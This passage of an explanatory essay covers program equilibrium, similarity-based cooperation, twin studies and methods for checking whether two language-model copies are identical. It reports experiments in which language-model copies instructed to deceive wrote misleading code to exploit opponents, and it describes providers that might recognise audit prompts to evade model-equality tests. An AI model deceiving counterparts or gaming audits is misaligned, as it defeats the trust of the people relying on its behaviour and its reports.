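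With three players, simulation runs into trouble again. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average when ε is 5 per cent, and their number can grow without limit. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number down but can hide who is to blame for a defection. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cooperation gives all three players 3, while each defection gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects and only player 1 punishes him, he still gets 8. Player 3 must defect as well to bring him down to 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, she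 can't tell whether he started it or was punishing player 3.

They solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Each shortened list has fewer numbers before the stopping point, so the simulations can't go on forever. The programs can then check a whole simulated history to find who defected first. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, so it can't cooperate in simulation and defect in reality. With the shared list, these programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without the list, no simulation-based programs of the kind they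 consider can sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's method can.

Nobody has yet defined what makes such programs robust. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that researchers rely on an intuitive idea that harmless differences shouldn't matter. He says it is unclear which differences are harmless, or how severely a program should punish an opponent who defects 5 per cent more often than expected. Functional decision theorists have a similar problem with near-copies, though a player who submits a program at least knows which rule it follows.

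### Cooperation from a similarity score

Players who cannot read each other's code may still learn how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four co-authors study players who submit policies and then see a single number measuring how different the policies are. A natural policy is to cooperate if the number is below some threshold and defect otherwise.

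Suppose for simplicity that policies differ only in their thresholds, and that the score is the gap between them. If the agent cooperates whenever the score is at most 0.1, a counterpart can exploit her by setting his threshold at 0.04. The score is then 0.06, so she cooperates, but he defects because the score exceeds his threshold. Only a threshold of zero protects her completely, but it is as fragile as comparing texts.

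Noise can help sustain cooperation. Suppose each player sees the gap between their thresholds plus a separate random number between 0 and 1, and both set their thresholds at 1, so that they always cooperate. If one player lowers his threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. He then cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the other player cooperates 90 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains him 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 3 to him, so he gains 0.2 from his defections and loses 0.3 from the other player's. Larger reductions also leave him worse off, so the players can sustain full cooperation without an exact match.

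In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score for their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. They varied the score from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in seven decisions out of ten, and went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

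When models cooperated, they often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed he would otherwise defect. If the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, this reasoning favours cooperation when the score is above one half. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

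The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Models also overestimated their similarity to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they often gave different answers, but rated themselves as very similar after reading each other's answers and reasoning. When they played using scores based on how often their answers agreed, they earned 1.02 on average, barely more than the 1 they would have earned from mutual defection. Using their own inflated ratings, they earned 1.62.

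In the study where players submit policies, their choice of policy affects the score, so a causal theorist has reason to submit a cooperative one. In the experiments with language models, the score was fixed before the model chose. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal theorist who regards such a score as a mere correlation will defect however high it is.

### Language models that read and write programs

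People who enter programs in prisoner's dilemma tournaments have mostly relied on shortcuts. Filan describes one tournament in which many entries searched for text meant to signal "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier one whose winner, he thinks, contained the text other programs were searching for and defected anyway.

Language models can often predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running a deterministic strategy for ten rounds gives the answer, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the comments removed and the strategies' names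 disguised, and 84 per cent of the time with nearly every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Strategies that involved chance were harder to classify.

They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy rewrote its program over ten rounds, and before each rewrite it could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the main users of misleading code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a more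 complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The models continued to adapt to their opponents when they rewrote their programs, but the programs themselves relied mainly on the history of play. That is reasonable in a repeated game, but players who meet only once have no such history. The 88 per cent accuracy is also weak evidence of how models would cope with code designed to mislead them, because none of the strategies they read were written for that purpose.

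### Dependence without sameness

These examples show that an agent can have strong grounds for cooperating with a program that doesn't run her algorithm. FairBot and Oesterheld's program compute different functions, since only Oesterheld's sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, yet they reliably cooperate with each other. Programs A and B compute the same function, but one exploits the other. Each player needs to know how the other program responds to hers, and reading its code can reveal this in cases where checking whether the two programs are the same would mislead her.

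The success of programs like FairBot is not evidence that functional decision theory is right and causal decision theory is wrong. Barasz and colleagues drew inspiration from philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, and they think their results support some of the intuitions behind superrationality, but a causal theorist can use the same programs. Suppose she knows that her counterpart has submitted FairBot. If she submits FairBot too, she gets $1,000,000, and if she submits a program that always defects, she gets $1,000. The other program reads whatever she submits, so her choice causes it to cooperate or defect. Program equilibrium also fits causal reasoning, because it holds the other player's program fixed while she considers changing her own.

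The theories disagree if the agent is a program and her counterpart already has her code. Suppose she follows causal decision theory and faces FairBot. Nothing she does now can change the code FairBot reads, so she defects. FairBot therefore finds no proof that she will cooperate, and she gets $1,000. She would have liked to replace her code before anyone read it, but it is too late. An agent in her position who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if her function returned "cooperate". FairBot's choice depends on whether it can prove that her function returns this, so if FairBot could find a proof, she should cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000 without replacing her code.

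An agent who reads FairBot's code can see that its choice depends on her output, so she has a reason to draw the arrow in her dependency graph without deciding when two algorithms are the same. This is the best support that program games give to functional decision theory, and it also helps with the theory's largest gap. But the theory's founders defined such dependence by a shared function, and a program can prove something about the agent's function without computing it. Levinstein and Soares had already stretched the definition to cover an appointment book. Anyone who accepts these cases should treat a shared function as one source of dependence among several.

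These programs also differ from agents who follow a decision theory. Filan observes that Tennenholtz's program doesn't calculate expected utility. Its programmer wrote in the rule, and the same is true of FairBot. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't show that FairBot could prove that a functional agent would cooperate, since her choice depends on her probabilities and on a graph that someone has to supply.

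These methods also do not help the twins in the original dilemma, who have no code to read. A FairBot with no information about the other player's program would find no proof that the program cooperates, so two such FairBots would both defect, even if they were exact copies. Functional agents who know that they are copies would cooperate, but they would have to learn this without reading each other's code.

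## What evidence exists in practice for people and for copied software

No two people are exact copies, so researchers cannot run the twin dilemma with human players as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it. They have instead studied people who are alike in some respect, such as clever friends or identical twins. Software can be copied exactly, and engineers can check several things that a human twin would have to assume.

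### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The donation game that Oesterheld uses is a simplified version of a real experiment. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints the letter he sent to twenty friends in 1983 and describes their replies. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against each of the other 19. For every pairing, *Scientific American* paid two cooperators $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore receive $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright, asked them not to consult anyone, and had them phone in their choices with a short explanation.

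Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate. He knew these people well but misjudged several of them. He had predicted that Dorothy Denning would cooperate and her husband Peter would defect, and they did the opposite.

Friends who made the same choice often had quite different reasons. Among the defectors, David Policansky argued that defecting pays more whatever the others do. Martin Gardner compared the problem to Newcomb's, found himself in an endless regress, and reluctantly defected. The mathematician Bob Wolf called it a paradox with no rational solution and concluded that he should therefore defect. Among the cooperators, Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Charles Brenner didn't want an international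 journal to record him as a defector, although the letter was meant to rule out concerns other than money. Their answers alone would have put these three in the same group, but their ways of deciding had almost nothing in common.

The 14–6 split shows that the friends were not all twins, since twenty twins would have given the same answer, but it can't show much about weaker links between them. If each friend independently had a 30 per cent chance of cooperating, six cooperators would be the most likely result. Six would be just as likely if the wording of the letter had set that chance at 30 per cent for everyone, where different wording would have set it at 80 per cent. Hofstadter would have needed many groups to distinguish these two explanations. With independent choices at 30 per cent, more than 95 per cent of groups of twenty would contain between two and ten cooperators, so a wider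 spread would suggest that a shared influence was affecting everyone in a group.

Scott Buresh's reply comes closest to the reasoning used in functional decision theory. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that everyone else was going through the same mental process, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. When Hofstadter told him that most of the others had defected too, Buresh was furious with them.

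Buresh used his own mind as a model of other people's and forecast the group's choices well. He treated the forecast as fixed while he chose, as a causal theorist would. Hofstadter thought Buresh should have taken into account that the others were making the same calculation. But an accurate forecast of how many people will cooperate doesn't establish that any of them would have chosen differently if Buresh had.

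### Twins who play each other

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share half of theirs on average. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma against their co-twins. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins, and more steadily over time.

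Identical twins may cooperate because they think alike, but they may also care more about each other. Segal and Hershberger's hypothesis came from evolutionary theory, which predicts that people favour relatives according to how many genes they share. The table uses Hofstadter's payoffs to show how far caring alone could explain cooperation. It gives the total value of each choice to a player who counts her co-twin's dollars at some fraction of her own.

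| Weight on the co-twin's dollars | If the co-twin cooperates | If the co-twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Cooperating 6, defecting 5 | Cooperating 5, defecting 2 |
| Half | Cooperating 4.5, defecting 5 | Cooperating 2.5, defecting 1.5 |

A player who values her co-twin's winnings as much as her own cooperates whatever the co-twin does, while one who values them half as much as her own cooperates only if she expects the co-twin to defect. So if people valued a twin's winnings in proportion to the genes they share, identical twins would cooperate more than fraternal twins even if no player ever thought about how the other reasons.

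Segal (2017), in *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, describes a survey of twins who grew up in different families and met later. About 80 per cent of the identical twins felt closer to their co-twin than to a best friend, or found the co-twin more familiar, compared with about 60 per cent of the fraternal twins. Only 20 to 30 per cent felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Segal thinks noticing how similar they are draws twins together. If she is right, the pairs who reason most alike will also tend to be the fondest of each other, so it will be hard to separate affection from likeness.

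Repetition creates another difficulty, because the twin dilemma has only one round. In a repeated game, a twin can cooperate now in the hope that her co-twin will cooperate later, and she can respond to what he has already done.

Affection is less of a problem in tasks where the players want the same thing. In tacit coordination, two people try to give the same answer without discussing it, and being fond of someone doesn't tell you which answer they will pick. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all aged 7 to 13. The children answered questions individually and also while trying to match. Identical twins agreed significantly more than either of the other groups. This is better evidence of similar thinking, although identical twins may also have shared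 more experiences, and children who agree on an answer could have reached it by different routes.

### Twins who play strangers

Twins' concern for each other matters much less when they play in anonymous groups. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) brought twins to a hall at Keio University and seated co-twins on opposite sides. Each participant joined an anonymous group of four, received 20 points, and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each point, while the group as a whole gained.

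Each participant stated how much she would contribute without knowing what the others had done, and how much she would contribute if the others' average were 1 point, 2 points, and so on up to 20. Her answers describe part of her decision function, because they give its output for many inputs instead of one. They can therefore show differences that a single choice would not. For example, someone who always contributes 10 points and someone who matches the others' average make the same contribution when that average is 10.

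Identical twins made only slightly similar choices. Across 98 identical pairs, co-twins' unconditional contributions, made without knowing what others had done, had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. For the conditional answers, the correlation rose from 0.09 when the others contributed least to 0.21 when they contributed most. In a later online version with different returns, Hiraishi and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in unconditional contributions, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 per cent. Using the earlier results as a starting point lowered the estimate to 8 per cent.

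The low figures don't necessarily mean that twins reason differently. Seventy-three people took part in both versions, about three years apart, and the correlation between their unconditional contributions in the two was only 0.24. If a person's earlier contribution predicts her later one this poorly, we can't expect her twin's to predict it well. The rules changed between the two versions, which may explain some of the change in contributions, and the people who came back were less generous than the others.

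These numbers are also much too rough to answer the question an evidential agent would ask. If two people are equally likely to cooperate, the correlation between their yes-or-no choices equals a − b, the amount by which one person's cooperation raises the probability of the other's. A correlation of 0.05 would then be 50 times what the million-dollar dilemma requires, but less than half of what the donation game requires. With 98 pairs, however, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so a true value of zero, or slightly below, would be unsurprising. Detecting a correlation of 0.001, the level the million-dollar dilemma requires, would take about four million pairs, so no feasible twin study could settle whether cooperating is worthwhile when the stakes are that lopsided.

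Two people can also be disposed to respond in similar ways and still behave very differently because they have lived different lives. Segal describes Jack and Oskar, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a Catholic German mother. Their parents separated when the twins were six months old, and Oskar grew up in Nazi Germany while Jack grew up in British-controlled Trinidad. Oskar feared that someone would discover his Jewish roots and became strongly pro-German. Jack feared that someone would discover his German roots and became strongly pro-British. Each later realised that he would have held the other's views if they had changed places. This is only an anecdote, but a functional theorist would see the brothers as one function given two inputs. An outsider who observed their politics would have concluded that they ran different functions.

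### A person's knowledge of her own side

An agent needs to know her own algorithm to find out whether a counterpart shares it. Kocurek points out that most people can't inspect theirs. They have to guess at it from what they remember doing and the reasons that occur to them.

The reasons people give can be a poor guide to how they decided. Wolf told Hofstadter that the dilemma had no rational answer, then presented his choice as a logical conclusion. Hofstadter challenged him on this but never got an explanation that satisfied him. Perhaps Wolf's stated argument had little to do with why he defected, or perhaps it relied on an unstated premise. Even if someone else had given Wolf exactly the same argument, he could not have been sure that they had both reached their decisions in the same way.

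A person can try to fill in her own table by asking what she would do in various situations, as the participants in the public goods game did. Her answers are forecasts of her own behavior, and the people tested three years apart show how much such answers can change. There may also be no definite answer for her to find. Buresh went back and forth, and might have cooperated if asked at another moment. A functional agent therefore can't tell whether his function returned "defect" or something like "cooperate a third of the time", and these have different consequences for anyone who shares it.

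What a person notices about herself can even make cooperation harder. Wolf invented a game in which twenty former classmates each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until a player feels slight doubt. If the others are like her, she has reason to think they feel it too, which gives her more reason to doubt. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". A player should hold back only if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all 19 others will. If they decide independently, each must be at least 88.6 per cent likely to hold back. Players who are sure they are alike but unsure what they themselves will do can quickly fall below that level.

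### Whether two machines hold and run the same program

By the strictest standard, two copies of a language model count as twins in a dilemma only if both machines hold the same program, run it on the same input, and get the same output. The program includes the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers fixed by training) and the code that computes with them.

A cryptographic hash can establish that two files are the same without anyone reading them through. It turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long under the common standard SHA-256. Identical files give identical strings, and changing one bit gives a very different string. Nobody is known to have produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hashes of two sets of weights match, the weights are practically certain to match too.

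Different hashes show that two files differ, but not that they compute different functions. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of a neural network, together with all their connections, changes the file and its hash, but the network still computes the same function apart from tiny rounding differences. Saving the same numbers in another format also changes the hash. Comparing hashes therefore has the same limitation as Tennenholtz's program, which does not cooperate with a reworded version of itself.

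A hash also identifies only a file, so the owner of a machine might publish the hash of one model while running another. *Hardware attestation* is meant to detect this. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a new random number. A protected part of the processor hashes the software the machine has loaded, then signs the hash and the random number together with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one she expected. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old signed hash.

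The report covers only what the processor measured. If it measured the code but not the weights, the code could load a different model afterwards. The code could also forward each question to another computer and return that computer's answer. To rule out both, the measurement has to include everything that affects the answer, and the program has to sign its answers with a key that never leaves the protected part of the machine.

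Attestation also assumes that nobody can extract the hardware's secrets. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that spies on the memory of fully updated Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. In some cases they recovered the key that signs the reports, and anyone with that key can vouch for software that isn't running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the person under suspicion has if they own it.

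A language model in a conversation normally can't run any of these checks. Its prompt may include a statement that the other player has the same weights, but the same statement could appear there if it were false. Access to its own weights wouldn't help much, because reading billions of numbers doesn't reveal what the model will decide. The model may therefore have as little information about its own procedure as a person has about theirs, even though the engineers who run it know that two copies are identical.

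### Different prompts and random sampling

Copies with identical weights compute the same output only if they receive the same input. One copy's prompt may begin "you are player 1" and another's "you are player 2", and their inputs may also contain different instructions, earlier conversations or dates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's copies of Kimi K2 behaved differently under different instructions, although they all had the same weights.

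The effect of different inputs is easier to test in copied software than in people, because human twins can't be reset and given each other's experiences. An engineer can restart both copies, give each the other's prompt, and see whether the decision changes. If it never does, the difference between the prompts probably doesn't matter, though the usual limits on testing apply.

Two copies of a language model can still produce different outputs from the same input. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose two copies each have a 70 per cent chance of cooperating and draw independently. They make the same choice 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), the same rate as two unrelated players who each cooperate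 70 per cent of the time. Over a thousand such games, their choices would show almost no correlation.

Yet the copies are still linked, because both draws use a probability that comes from the same function. If that function had returned 100 per cent, both copies would have cooperated. Hofstadter worked out what happens in his two-player game when both players cooperate with the same probability p. Each can expect

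1 + 3p − p² dollars.

This rises from $1 when p is zero to $2.61 when p is 0.7 and $3 when p is 1. An agent who knows that her copy uses the same p should therefore want p to be 1. The copies' choices are uncorrelated, so someone who looks only for correlations between individual choices will miss the function they share. The twins with a common upbringing had strongly correlated choices but no shared function.

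### Variation when nothing is left to chance

Engineers can remove the random draw by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) of Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore have matched word for word less than 8 per cent of the time.

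All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Small differences like this led to different text later on.

The cause is rounding. A computer that stores about 16 digits of each number will calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of the steps can therefore change a result slightly. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen. So one copy's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, which is not normally considered part of its input.

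He rewrote the relevant software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This made the system slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model.

Differences in hardware can matter more. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models at temperature zero while changing the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning, a small early difference can grow as the text continues.

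None of these figures measures how often two copies would disagree about a prisoner's dilemma. Copies can phrase their reasoning in 80 ways and still always cooperate, or they could write identical text for pages and choose differently at the last word if the two options were nearly tied. Finding the probability that their choices match requires measuring the decision itself, at the settings the copies will use.

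Yudkowsky and Soares would probably treat rounding as they treat a cosmic ray striking a calculator, as an occasional error in a machine that otherwise computes the shared function. This works well when one act scores much higher than the others. Near a tie, what the function returns is less clear, because exact arithmetic would give an answer that neither machine reliably produces.

An agent can still be confident in the whole chain when the copies are under one operator's control. If it is 99 per cent confident in each of the four links, given that the earlier ones hold, it should be about 96 per cent confident in all four, which is far more than any of the dilemmas so far has required. MacAskill's worry about foreign notation doesn't arise, because both copies use the same words for the same acts.

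### Testing a model from the outside

People who use a model over the internet usually have no hash or attestation to check. They can send prompts and compare the answers with those of a model they trust. Even the right model's answers to the same prompt vary, so they have to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out the standard version in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects answers from the service and from a reference copy of the weights, then compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are between the two. She repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets to see how large a difference arises by chance. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, she concludes that the service's answers come from a different distribution than the reference model's. With an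 average of ten samples per prompt, their best test had a median success rate of 77.4 per cent at detecting various alterations. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave different distributions from the weights Meta had released.

A service that hasn't substituted another model might still fail to match, because it runs the right weights with less precise arithmetic or adds its own instructions to the prompt. Passing doesn't prove identity, just as a counterpart's 300 matching answers didn't.

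A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), considered providers that try to avoid detection by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising tests and answering them with the real model. It found that tests based only on text have trouble with such providers. One reason is that if only a tenth of the answers come from the substitute, the gap between the distributions shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. Access to the model's token probabilities helps, but many services don't provide it. The paper discusses attested hardware as a stronger solution.

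*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) proposes a test that is harder for the service to recognise. The tester sends ordinary-looking prompts and takes one answer to each. She generates several answers to the same prompt with her own copy of the model, scores all the answers by the probability her copy assigns to their words, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If its answers cluster near the top or bottom over many prompts, something differs between the two.

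All these tests compare behaviour, so at best they support the claim that two services compute nearly the same function on prompts like those tried. That may be enough for an agent who follows functional decision theory, since the theory is about functions. But a model trained to imitate another could do well on the same tests and still choose differently from it in an unfamiliar dilemma.

### Models told that they face themselves

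A model playing against its copy can use that fact only if something in its input indicates it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four language models play a repeated public goods game, telling them in one condition that they were playing "another AI agent" and in the other that they were playing themselves. Being told they were playing themselves made the models cooperate more in some settings and less in others.

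An agent that followed functional decision theory and believed the message would have more reason to contribute when facing a copy. The models that became less generous evidently either did not follow the theory or did not believe the message. Those that became more generous may have reasoned that a copy would do as they did. They might equally have been continuing a story in which people are loyal to their own side, or have expected a copy to reward them in later rounds.

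The experiments by Kundu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Most of the models they tested with meaningless similarity scores didn't recognise the scores as noise. These models responded to a number in the prompt, whether or not it measured anything about how the players decide.

To separate the effect of what a model is told about its opponent from the effect of shared computation, researchers would have to vary the two independently. Some models would face real copies and others different models, and half of each group would receive a true description of the opponent and half a false one. If behaviour followed only the description, the experiment would show how models respond to being told about copies. To study the computation, researchers could then change the problem for both players, as in the earlier test for a shared function, and see whether real copies switched to defecting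 at the same points more often than different models did. Even if the copies did, this would not show that either model had recognised the link or cooperated because of it.

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot choices by people told that they are equally bright | How often such people cooperate, and what reasons they give | Whether any two choices are linked |
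| Identical and fraternal twins playing each other | Identical twins cooperate more | Whether they do so from likeness, affection or hope of later rewards |
| Twins trying to match answers without talking | Identical children think of the same answers more often | Whether they reach the answers in the same way |
| Twins playing anonymous strangers | Resemblance in contributions is weak | How much of the mismatch is noise in each person |
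| A person's account of her own reasoning | Which considerations she was aware of | The procedure that produced her choice |
| Matching hashes | Two files are identical | Whether either file is the one running |
| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded the measured software | Whether the measurement is complete and the signing key still secret |
| Swapping two copies' prompts | Whether the difference between the prompts affects the decision | Inputs that nobody tried |
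| Repeated runs at fixed settings | How often one model agrees with itself | Agreement on other prompts, machines or settings |
| Statistical tests of two services | Their answers have similar distributions on the tested prompts | Rare differences, imitation, and providers that recognise the test |
| Games in which models are told that they face copies | How models respond to that message | Whether the opponent is a copy, and whether a shared function ties the choices |
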